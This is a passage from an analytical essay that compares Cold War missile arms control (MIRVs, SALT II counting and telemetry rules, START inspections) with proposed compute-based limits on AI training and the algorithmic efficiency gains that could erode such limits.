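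Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, accepted the arithmetic but argued that it applied only to missiles in silos. ("MAD" is mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.) Submarines at sea were much harder to attack, and both countries were relying on them more. In 1963 submarine missiles made up 18 percent of America's strategic launchers, including bombers. By 1975 they made up 31 percent in both countries.

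MIRVs even made retaliation more certain in one respect, because each submarine missile that survived an attack could strike more targets. The Poseidon submarines could carry more than twice as many warheads as all the American silos. Potter also cited a 1974 estimate by Defense Secretary James Schlesinger that the United States could kill over 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy over 75 percent of Soviet industry even after a Soviet attack more devastating than the Pentagon thought possible.

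Potter's argument was weaker for the Soviet Union. In 1969, when a ban on MIRV testing still looked possible, only 14 percent of Soviet launchers were on submarines and about three-quarters were in silos. The United States also had better anti-submarine technology and a geographical advantage. Potter concluded that Soviet leaders had good reason to fear American MIRVs then.

The equal shares of 1975 are also slightly misleading, because they are based on launchers rather than warheads. Soviet submarines had no MIRVs until 1978, so the share of Soviet warheads at sea must have fallen below 31 percent as the Soviet Union put MIRVs on its silo-based missiles.

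Schlesinger put the probability of a massive Soviet first strike close to zero. He was more worried that Soviet leaders would think their larger missiles gave them an advantage and take risks in a crisis. Potter agreed that MIRVs could be destabilizing if leaders feared them, even if the fear was unfounded.

### The later case for disarming strikes

Forty years after Potter's paper, Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was making nuclear arsenals vulnerable again. "Counterforce" means attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their shorter version for policymakers, accepts that disarming attacks were nearly impossible for much of the nuclear age. States could protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having a great many. Lieber and Press argue that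 more accurate weapons have undermined hardening, better sensors threaten hiding, and cuts in arsenals since the Cold War have weakened the protection that large numbers gave.

They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If each warhead succeeded or failed independently, an attacker would have needed about 24 of the 1985 warheads to match one from 2017. In the standard formula for attacks on silos, reducing CEP fivefold produces the same improvement if the warhead's lethal radius stays the same.

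Lieber and Press give 200 silos as an example of a force that such an attack could plausibly eliminate. With one warhead aimed at each silo, about 20 missiles would survive on average. With two warheads per silo, about two missiles would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be only 13 percent. A third warhead per silo would raise that chance to 82 percent, again assuming that failures are independent. Whether this would be enough depends on how much risk an attacker would accept. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school of thought in which a vulnerable arsenal still deters strongly, because even a small chance of retaliation is frightening.

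An attacker would also have to find the weapons that are not in silos. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and faster data processing, have made the task easier, though they still call it a major challenge.

They also report that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine at sea. If so, the Soviet ability to retaliate was less secure than one would have judged from the number of submarines. Still, trailing submarines is easier than sinking all of them before any can fire.

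In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), a published exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that the original article had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were vulnerable. They therefore doubted that a new era of counterforce had begun for the United States. Their objection is compatible with the claim about Soviet submarines, since one country's submarines can be much easier to find than another's.

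International Security's brief concedes that the most powerful countries should still be able to protect their arsenals. It predicts that weaker countries with smaller arsenals will struggle, and that the gap between strong and weak will widen. Huntington expected rapid innovation to narrow that gap. The type of innovation may explain the difference. Ironclads and Dreadnoughts made the leader's old ships obsolete, so rivals no longer had to match its old fleet. Better guidance and the new Trident fuze make existing missiles more useful, so the leader keeps the advantage it has built up.

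Lieber and Press also argue that further nuclear cuts could be dangerous, because they would leave fewer targets for increasingly capable attackers. If an attacker fires one warhead at each silo, with a 90 percent chance of destroying it, a force of 1,000 missiles would have about 100 left, compared with about 20 for a force of 200. A low numerical limit that was safe when the parties agreed to it could therefore become unsafe as accuracy improved, even if both sides complied.

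No state has attempted a disarming strike against a nuclear power, so the dispute rests on calculations and judgments about what leaders would risk. The calculations show that better warheads made a fixed number of launchers more dangerous to silos, but they do not show that any state could have escaped retaliation. The evidence against a decisive advantage is strongest for attacks on the United States from the late 1960s onward, because of its submarines. It is much weaker for American attacks on the Soviet Union around 1970, when most Soviet missiles were in silos and only the United States was deploying MIRVs.

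## How treaties tried to limit quality

Limits on quality are older than nuclear weapons. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and the size and armament of each ship. A new battleship could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry no gun larger than 16 inches. The limits for cruisers were 10,000 tons and 8 inches. The treaty had no inspectors and relied on each government to report its new ships' dimensions to the others. Navies could still improve anything the treaty did not measure, such as engines and aiming equipment.

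Missiles also have dimensions that a treaty can limit, such as length and weight. But the improvements that mattered most in the 1970s, extra warheads and better accuracy, came from changes inside the missile that satellites could not see. Negotiators who wanted to limit these improvements had to find a moment when they became visible, usually a flight test.

### The proposed ban on MIRVs

American officials considered a ban on tests before the first MIRV flew. According to Kieninger, State Department experts proposed in January 1967 that both sides stop testing any new kind of weapon, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that a ban on MIRV tests would require on-site inspection. Evidence at the time suggested that photographic satellites could verify such a ban.

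Deployed missiles were the harder problem, since nobody could tell from a distance how many warheads they carried. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA assistant director for science and intelligence, told a Senate subcommittee that even inspection would be difficult (quoted in Potter). An inspector would have to arrive at short notice, before the crew could swap the warheads, and then look inside the reentry vehicle or examine it at close range with something like X-rays. Scoville expected the Soviet Union to refuse such inspections and doubted that the United States would accept them. A ban therefore had to stop the flight tests, which were visible from outside, before either side had finished them.

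Harold Brown, the defense secretary when the two countries signed SALT II, later estimated in Senate testimony cited by Lowenthal that a weapon system needs 20 to 30 tests before its owner can consider it reliable. A ban in the summer of 1969, after the first seven American MIRV tests, would have stopped the programme well short of that range, while the full schedule of 28 flights would have put it near the top.

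Ordinary negotiations were too slow to stop MIRVs before testing was finished. The United States completed its tests in about two years, whereas the SALT talks opened in November 1969 and took two and a half years to produce an agreement. Supporters of a ban therefore wanted both sides to stop testing early. Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium in April 1969, and Scientific American's *The Limitation of Strategic Arms* (1970) argued that an early ban on further MIRV tests would greatly improve the prospects for the talks. The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary without the protections of a treaty.

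In *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control*, Scoville (1977) recommended that governments stop a programme first and then negotiate a treaty to make the halt permanent. There were precedents for this. President Kennedy had stopped American nuclear tests in the atmosphere two months before negotiators agreed on the treaty banning them, and Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the international convention. The opposing position also had a precedent, because an informal pause in nuclear testing had collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests on a very large scale.

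In April 1970 the two governments exchanged proposals for a MIRV ban, and each proposal favoured the side that made it. The United States had nearly finished its tests, and the Soviet Union had not begun its own. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required on-site inspection. It would have stopped the Soviet programme before its first flight while the United States went on producing a tested design. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up. It included no inspection, so the United States would have had to trust that the Soviet Union was complying.

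Once both sides had tested MIRVs, Scoville's reasoning became an argument against a ban, because it implied that the chance to verify one had passed. In 1977, Potter called this a myth and thought a ban on land-based MIRVs was still practical. It would have removed the most accurate MIRVs and left only those on submarines.

### Counting rules in SALT II

The negotiators of SALT II could not see what each missile carried, so they agreed that one flight with MIRVs would make every missile of that type count as MIRVed. The treaty's agreed statements, reprinted in the National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, list seven such types, three American and four Soviet. The rule mattered most for the Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, which had flown both with MIRVs and with a single warhead. A government could therefore keep a new type of missile outside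 the MIRV limits only by never testing it with MIRVs.

Similarly, if one launcher had fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of its type counted. The parties also agreed that any launcher they later built or converted must have visible features showing whether it was for MIRVed missiles.

SALT II made bombers identifiable in a similar way. An aircraft of a heavy bomber type could be left out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not serve as a bomber. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 tanker aircraft of a bomber type such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force. In these cases negotiators could require the other side to make a difference visible instead of relying on differences that already were.

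Another rule limited the number of warheads per missile. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles than that type had carried in tests before 1 May 1979. The maximum was four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. Each side's one permitted new ICBM could carry no more than ten.

The negotiators also tried to prevent tests that would prepare a missile for extra warheads without releasing them. A MIRVed missile carries its reentry vehicles on a final stage called a bus, which manoeuvres before releasing each one. An engineer could program the bus to make 14 release manoeuvres while carrying only ten reentry vehicles. SALT II therefore counted every release manoeuvre, whether or not the bus released anything. Lowenthal mentions reports that the Soviet Union had tested the SS-18 in a way that would allow it to release 14 reentry vehicles.

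A related rule set a minimum weight for reentry vehicles, because lighter ones would have left room for more on each missile. On an existing type of MIRVed ICBM, neither side could use a reentry vehicle lighter than the lightest it had already tested on that type.

### The Minuteman III problem

Counting warheads by the number tested on a missile can greatly overstate how many a force carries. The 550 Minuteman IIIs carried three warheads each, or 1,650 in total, but under a strict rule based on the seven tested, the total would have been 3,850. Lowenthal's figures for 1982 show similar gaps for other missiles.

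| Missile | Number | Warheads carried by each | Most tested | Total carried | Total under a strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 7 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon | 320 | 9 or 10 | 14 | 2,880–3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 | 308 | 1, 8 or 10 | 14 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

SALT II did not limit the total number of warheads, so the overstatement did little harm. The United States declared that its Minuteman IIIs carried no more than three warheads and promised not to test or deploy them with more. The Soviet Union could watch for further tests but could not check how many warheads the deployed missiles carried. Since the missile had already flown with seven warheads, the United States might have been able to add more without a new series of tests.

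The gap became a serious problem in 1982, when President Reagan proposed a limit on warheads. His plan for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) would have allowed each side 5,000 missile warheads, with no more than 2,500 on ICBMs. If each Minuteman III counted as three warheads, the United States could keep all 550 missiles and have 850 warheads left for other ICBMs. If each counted as seven, it could keep only 357 and no other ICBMs.

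Lowenthal saw two risks in the strict rule. A government would have a reason to load every missile to the maximum, since each would count as full anyway. The rule would also force both sides to keep fewer launchers, which would give an attacker fewer targets and might make a first strike more tempting. But with forces that small, neither side could easily accept a promise alone about what the missiles carried, so the alternative was inspection.

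### New missile types and telemetry

SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be a "light" missile, no heavier than the Soviet SS-19. A missile counted as new if it differed from those flown before May 1979 in number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the equipment that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

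The negotiators also had to prevent a government from calling several different designs its one new type. They allowed some changes during development, but the design had to be fixed by the 25th launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first. After that, its length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight could not change by more than 5 percent. Twenty-five launches is in the middle of Brown's range, so the design had to be fixed at about the time it became reliable.

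The definition of a new type did not mention guidance. Engineers could halve a missile's CEP with a better guidance system, and the missile would still count as the old type if its size and weight stayed within the limits. The second version of the SS-18 had improved in much this way. Another article of the treaty expressly allowed both sides to modernize and replace their weapons.

Checking even the permitted changes was difficult. Satellites can photograph a missile's length, but throw-weight has to be worked out from how the missile performs in flight. During a test, a missile sends measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground, and the other side can intercept these signals. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt its telemetry after learning through espionage how much American satellites could pick up, according to *Technology and politics*,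 a study of verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

SALT II allowed encryption except when it "impedes verification". This left both sides to argue over which signals mattered. The treaty limited throw-weight but not accuracy, and information about throw-weight also helps an observer estimate accuracy. The Soviet Union therefore had a reason to hide some of the measurements the United States needed. The United States never formally proposed a complete ban on encryption, possibly because American weapons developers wanted to keep the option of using it.

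When the United States complained, Soviet officials reportedly asked which data it needed and which it thought were missing. American officials were reluctant to answer because doing so would have revealed a good deal about how American intelligence worked and what it could not see. The two sides could discuss such complaints in a joint commission, but the commission could not rule on them. SIPRI also pointed out that a country could avoid transmitting telemetry by recording the measurements on a tape inside the missile and recovering the tape after the test.

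Alleged Soviet violations of the limit on new types and the rule on encryption contributed to the end of SALT II, which the United States had never ratified. Reagan abandoned the treaty in 1986. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he accused the Soviet Union of deploying a second new type of ICBM, the SS-25, exceeding the limit on launchers, and encrypting telemetry. SIPRI mentions American press reports that the Soviet Union had encrypted all the telemetry from some SS-25 tests, which would have made it harder to determine whether the missile was within the 5 percent limits. SIPRI doubted that the Soviet Union was trying to hide a violation, because encrypting everything was so easy to notice.

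### Inspections under START

The START treaty of 1991 replaced some of these assumptions with inspection. In the United States Department of State's *START Treaty*, an accompanying list gives an agreed number of warheads for each existing type of missile, such as three for the Minuteman III. A new type counts as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles it has flown with. Each side could inspect missiles at the other's bases to check that they carried no more warheads than listed. The treaty also banned most encryption of telemetry and required the parties to exchange telemetry recordings.

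Scoville and Lowenthal had both doubted that the Soviet Union would allow inspectors to look at its warheads. Its agreement to do so removed the main obstacle to counting the warheads that missiles actually carried, but counting warheads did not measure their accuracy. An inspector who counts three reentry vehicles on a missile learns nothing about the quality of its guidance system or the type of fuze in each warhead.

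### Nuclear test bans

Governments also tried to slow the design of new warheads by restricting nuclear tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but allowed them underground. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and tested more often than before. Scoville concluded that the treaty had helped the environment but had not controlled arms.

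In July 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. The delay gave both sides time to finish testing larger weapons. The United States conducted three tests above the threshold in the three years before the signing and 15 in the 20 months before the ban was due to start, about nine times as many per month.

Seismographs can easily detect underground explosions, but judging their size is harder. Each side accused the other of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit, and SIPRI considered these accusations a good example of suspected violations that had probably not happened. A limit on explosive power also left other ways to make a weapon more effective. For example, the Navy received a new fuze for the 100-kiloton W76 warhead long after the United States stopped nuclear explosive tests in 1992.

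Governments found it easiest to keep bans on weapons they did not particularly want. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned nuclear weapons in orbit and on the ocean floor. Scoville noted that no country had planned to deploy weapons in either place, though the Outer Space Treaty stopped many design studies by aerospace companies. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences that the United States and the Soviet Union were already building, and Scoville regarded it as the only treaty up to 1977 that had limited their nuclear arsenals.

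Leaving a weapon out of an agreement could even encourage its development. The United States had no programme for long-range cruise missiles in the early 1970s. Scoville recounts that the defense secretary started one for submarines immediately after the 1972 summit, because the Interim Agreement did not specifically ban such missiles. By 1977 cruise missiles had become the main obstacle to SALT II.

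### Improvements that visible tests did not reveal

These treaties were most useful against improvements that a country could complete only through repeated tests in the open. A country has to fly an ICBM thousands of kilometres to prove that it works, whereas a developer can test an AI model inside a building. A new missile needed dozens of flights, which observers could use to establish its size and how many reentry vehicles it released. If the country later tried to add more reentry vehicles, it would probably want to test that change too.

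Better guidance also needed flight tests, but an observer could not determine a missile's accuracy by tracking where its reentry vehicle came down without knowing exactly where the crew had aimed it. American and Soviet estimates of the same missiles' CEP had differed so much that a treaty capping CEP would have produced constant disputes. Fuzes are even harder to monitor, because a country could test a new one on a flight that looked like a routine test of an old missile.

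A cap on test flights might have slowed these improvements too, since engineers would have had fewer chances to try out new parts of any kind. It would also have been easy to check, because observers would only have had to count launches. SIPRI considered a complete halt to missile tests, or a limit of a few per year, and thought either would amount to ending the arms race, but it did not expect governments to agree to one. A limit would also have had to allow the occasional flights that both countries used to check that their older missiles still worked, and engineers could have used those flights to test new guidance systems and fuzes.

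## What AI laws and treaty proposals count

A developer can train and test an AI model indoors, so most laws and proposals for limiting AI count the computing resources behind the model instead of observing the model itself. The main candidates for what to count differ in how much an outsider can see.

| Unit | What others can observe | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Factory output, sales records, and the chips themselves during an inspection | How much computing a state could do |
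| Data-centre power | Buildings, power lines, cooling equipment and heat | How many chips are running at a site |
| Training compute per run | Very little from outside; records and chip activity at a monitored site | How capable the resulting model is |
| Number of large training runs | The same | How often a state produces a new model |
| Chips used for inference | The chips, plus their network traffic if inspectors can measure it | How many model copies a state can run |

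States can estimate the number of chips and their power use partly from a distance. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks. Small groups of chips are much harder to find, and power use is only a rough measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

The other three units measure what the chips are doing, which usually requires access to the building. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping the network connections in a data centre. Inspectors would then use computers with no outside connection to check a random sample of the recorded work, partly to tell training from inference.

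A cap on the number of large training runs would resemble the cap on missile test flights that SIPRI considered. None of the proposals described below includes one, although a complete pause amounts to a cap of zero.

### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks even though it exceeds the threshold. The Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold itself.

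American state laws set the threshold ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers of these models must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

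These laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and none of them stops anyone from training a larger model. If the threshold is badly placed, some developers escape those duties or take them on needlessly. A treaty that banned training above a badly placed threshold could let a state build the system the treaty was supposed to prevent.

### Proposals for an international cap

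*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted that there had been few attempts to draft a concrete agreement, and offered one. Several others followed, with different limits. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for an international consortium. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use risk levels instead of a number, which is closer to a qualitative limit.

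The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

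It would also start below the scale of some existing models. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. MIRI chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and it considers setting the threshold too high much worse than setting it too low.

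A second limit would require any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two standard servers.

The two limits fit together reasonably well. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the book's website, rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would need four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. A small group could therefore secretly train a model that required approval, but could not quickly train a banned one. This margin would become less reassuring as algorithms improve.

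The website's draft also shows how many rules it takes to count chips and operations. It counts every type of chip in H100-equivalents. States would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction, much as the SALT parties had to destroy old silos in a way the other side could see.

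Post-training, the further training of a model after its first main run, needs a separate rule. The website's draft bans any post-training run above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and treats all further training of models that predate the treaty as post-training. Its wording would still let a developer apply to do several smaller runs on the same model, though the treaty's agency would have to review each run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. California's law instead adds the compute used in later training to the model's original total.

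The agency could also slow the connections between chips so that a cluster built to serve users would be hard to use for training, much as SALT II made some aircraft visibly unfit as bombers.

MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, another American nonprofit, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy proposal written as a story about the years up to 2040. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Its authors put the chance of anything like this happening at 3 to 15 percent, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the proposal (Hamamoto, 2026).

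Under the deal, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents first declare them, and within a year inspectors account for the chips of every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power. During that year, nobody may start a new training run, but companies can keep running their existing models. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres to check that no training is happening.

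Under Plan A, AI training would resume in 2030, but only in audited clusters. Both countries would move nearly all their chips into licensed sites that the other side's auditors could inspect, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander wrote parts of the plan and supports it. The two countries would allow more capable models in step with each other, pause around 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and continue cautiously from 2040.

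Plan A counts chips but does not limit their number. Hamamoto's figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents during the first count. By 2034, in the story, the total has grown more than 200-fold to 60 billion. The restraint comes from the rules about training. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander refers to both a "compute ceiling" and a "capabilities ceiling". Auditors could check the compute ceiling by measuring training runs, but checking the capabilities ceiling would require testing the models themselves.

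The plan projects that the first count will miss about 1 percent of the world's chips and that satellite images will later reveal half of those. The remaining 0.5 percent would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If one group had them all in one place and ran them at half speed, it could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under two days. They would probably be scattered, though, since the plan attributes most of the gap to smugglers who kept no customer records and to chips taken out of service. Alexander puts the hidden share higher, at 1.5 percent, and reports the project's estimate that a country using it in secret would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

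MIRI's draft agreement argues that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. It differs from Plan A on this partly because the two plans have different aims. Under Plan A, the legal projects keep improving until 2035, so a small secret project has to catch up with projects that are still advancing. Under MIRI's plan, the legal projects stop, so even a slow secret project could eventually overtake them.

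### Why compute

Advocates of counting compute usually say it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) explains that compute is detectable because large-scale AI development needs physical equipment, often gathered in big data centres, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

Advanced AI chips are "excludable", meaning that a government can stop others from getting them. Anyone can copy software across a border in seconds, but only a handful of factories make these chips, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using this control as the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses control over nuclear technology. A state could import advanced chips only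 if an international agency had certified its AI regulation.

"Quantifiable" means that compute comes in units that can be added up. Inspectors can total the chips at two sites, and a developer can total the operations in a training run. The quality of an algorithm has no comparable unit.

These reasons explain why compute is easy to control, but they don't show how closely it tracks what a model can do. The United Nations brief gives a more relevant reason, that compute is necessary, and reports that the amount used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. But a resource can be necessary without being a good measure of power. For example, every silo-based missile needed a launcher, yet the number of launchers revealed little about the number of warheads.

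AI laws and treaty proposals therefore resemble SALT fairly closely. Compute, like launchers, became the preferred unit largely because states could check it, at a time when the most capable models were usually those that had used the most compute.

The Nixon administration preferred a treaty that left MIRVs unrestricted, whereas MIRI and the AI Futures Project want AI capability to keep depending on compute, which is what their plans count. MIRI would restrict research into better algorithms. Under Plan A, regulators would steer developers towards improving their models with more training compute rather than new algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm.

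### A limit that only has to work for a while

A unit of account does not have to work forever. The EU can change its threshold, and MIRI says its numbers can be revised during negotiations and after the agreement takes effect.

Alexander goes further and treats the deal as temporary. He expects political tensions to break it eventually, as they broke the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. He also expects better chips and algorithms to make dangerous training possible on computers a university might own, at which point no count could reassure anyone. He concludes that the parties should use the time to make AI safe and aim to finish within a decade or two.

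For now, ordinary computers are not much of a loophole. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. The largest training run spread over separate locations had reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. At current growth rates, the computing power of consumer devices would roughly double by the mid-2030s. Plan A suggests that governments might then have to cap production or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so they could not train AI.

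SALT gives some reason to doubt that revision would come in time. The Interim Agreement was also meant to last only five years, but the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs within three. The EU can revise its own law, but rivals must agree to revise a treaty. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A goes into great detail about making compute visible but has no procedures for making decisions.

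The growing stock of chips could shorten the time available. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop advancing their AI but computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need less than six, because it would have far more chips. In Gan's main example, checking for cheating becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, still well short of Plan A's five-year pause. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the exact dates mean little, but the same effect would occur under any agreement that stopped training and let chips accumulate.

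Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises a similar objection and adds that software would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies must publish their new algorithms, and regulators then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could adopt all the banned algorithms almost at once. A cap on the number of chips would slow the buildup of hardware, but it would not remove algorithms that companies had already published.

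## How capability rises under a fixed compute limit

A cap on training compute limits how many operations a developer may use to train a model. The developer can still increase capability within the cap by improving the network's design, the data, the training that follows the main run, and the software around the finished model.

### Better models from the same compute

The largest change in network design in the past decade was the transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies nearly all of today's language models. It replaced designs such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one piece at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of the transformer and later refinements by training small models and changing one component at a time. Most refinements brought modest gains. A better optimiser,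 the rule that sets how far each weight moves after a mistake, raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so a modern transformer measured 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate results.

Developers have also learned to divide a compute budget better between network size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that most extra compute should go into larger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that network size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2023 models, this correction alone was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute, if developers had been following the earlier advice.

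Better data may have mattered more than better algorithms, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI. Developers once trained models on raw web text, but they now filter it heavily and add text written by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and needed only 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation does not by itself produce abilities that the larger model lacks. But under a new treaty, developers could distill large models that predated the cap, unless the treaty forbade it.

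Post-training raises capability further. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual techniques have usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Training models to reason at length before answering improved results on science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase would, though these models cost more to run.

Finally, developers can improve the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, manages its memory and connects it to tools. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that benchmark scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the harness and the amount of inference compute. A developer can therefore get better results from a finished model without further training, and an inspector measuring its training compute would see no change.

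### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers usually express improvements in training as gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. A developer who uses the same amount of compute as before then gets a model that would previously have needed three times as much. That larger amount is the model's effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date.

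The best-known estimate is that efficiency grows about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3), equivalent to a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). With updated data, Epoch AI reports a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is plainly false and could bias the result considerably.

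Ho and colleagues arrived at about sixfold by a different route. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

C = k × log(F) + b

Here *k* is the benefit of additional compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which share a training method, and found an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

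The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from 12 models across three generations of Meta's openly released Llama family. Estimating *k* from the second generation gives a gain of 4 times a year, while the third gives 20. If compute appears to help less, the method attributes more of the observed improvement to algorithms. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

The same work directly estimates how much progress would remain if training compute stopped growing. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and algorithms and data alone would have produced about 0.3, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A gain of that size would take three and a half years at 0.3 units a year, compared with about two years at 0.55.

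More recent estimates have not narrowed the range much. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure based on the price of running open models. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the price of achieving a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This figure is close to the original threefold estimate, although it measures the cost of running models rather than the cost of training them.

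### Catching up with known capabilities

Efficiency appears to grow much faster when developers are reproducing abilities that another model already has. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks fell over time. It estimated a median efficiency gain of 16 times a year between 2023 and 2025, and a weighted average of about 60 times.

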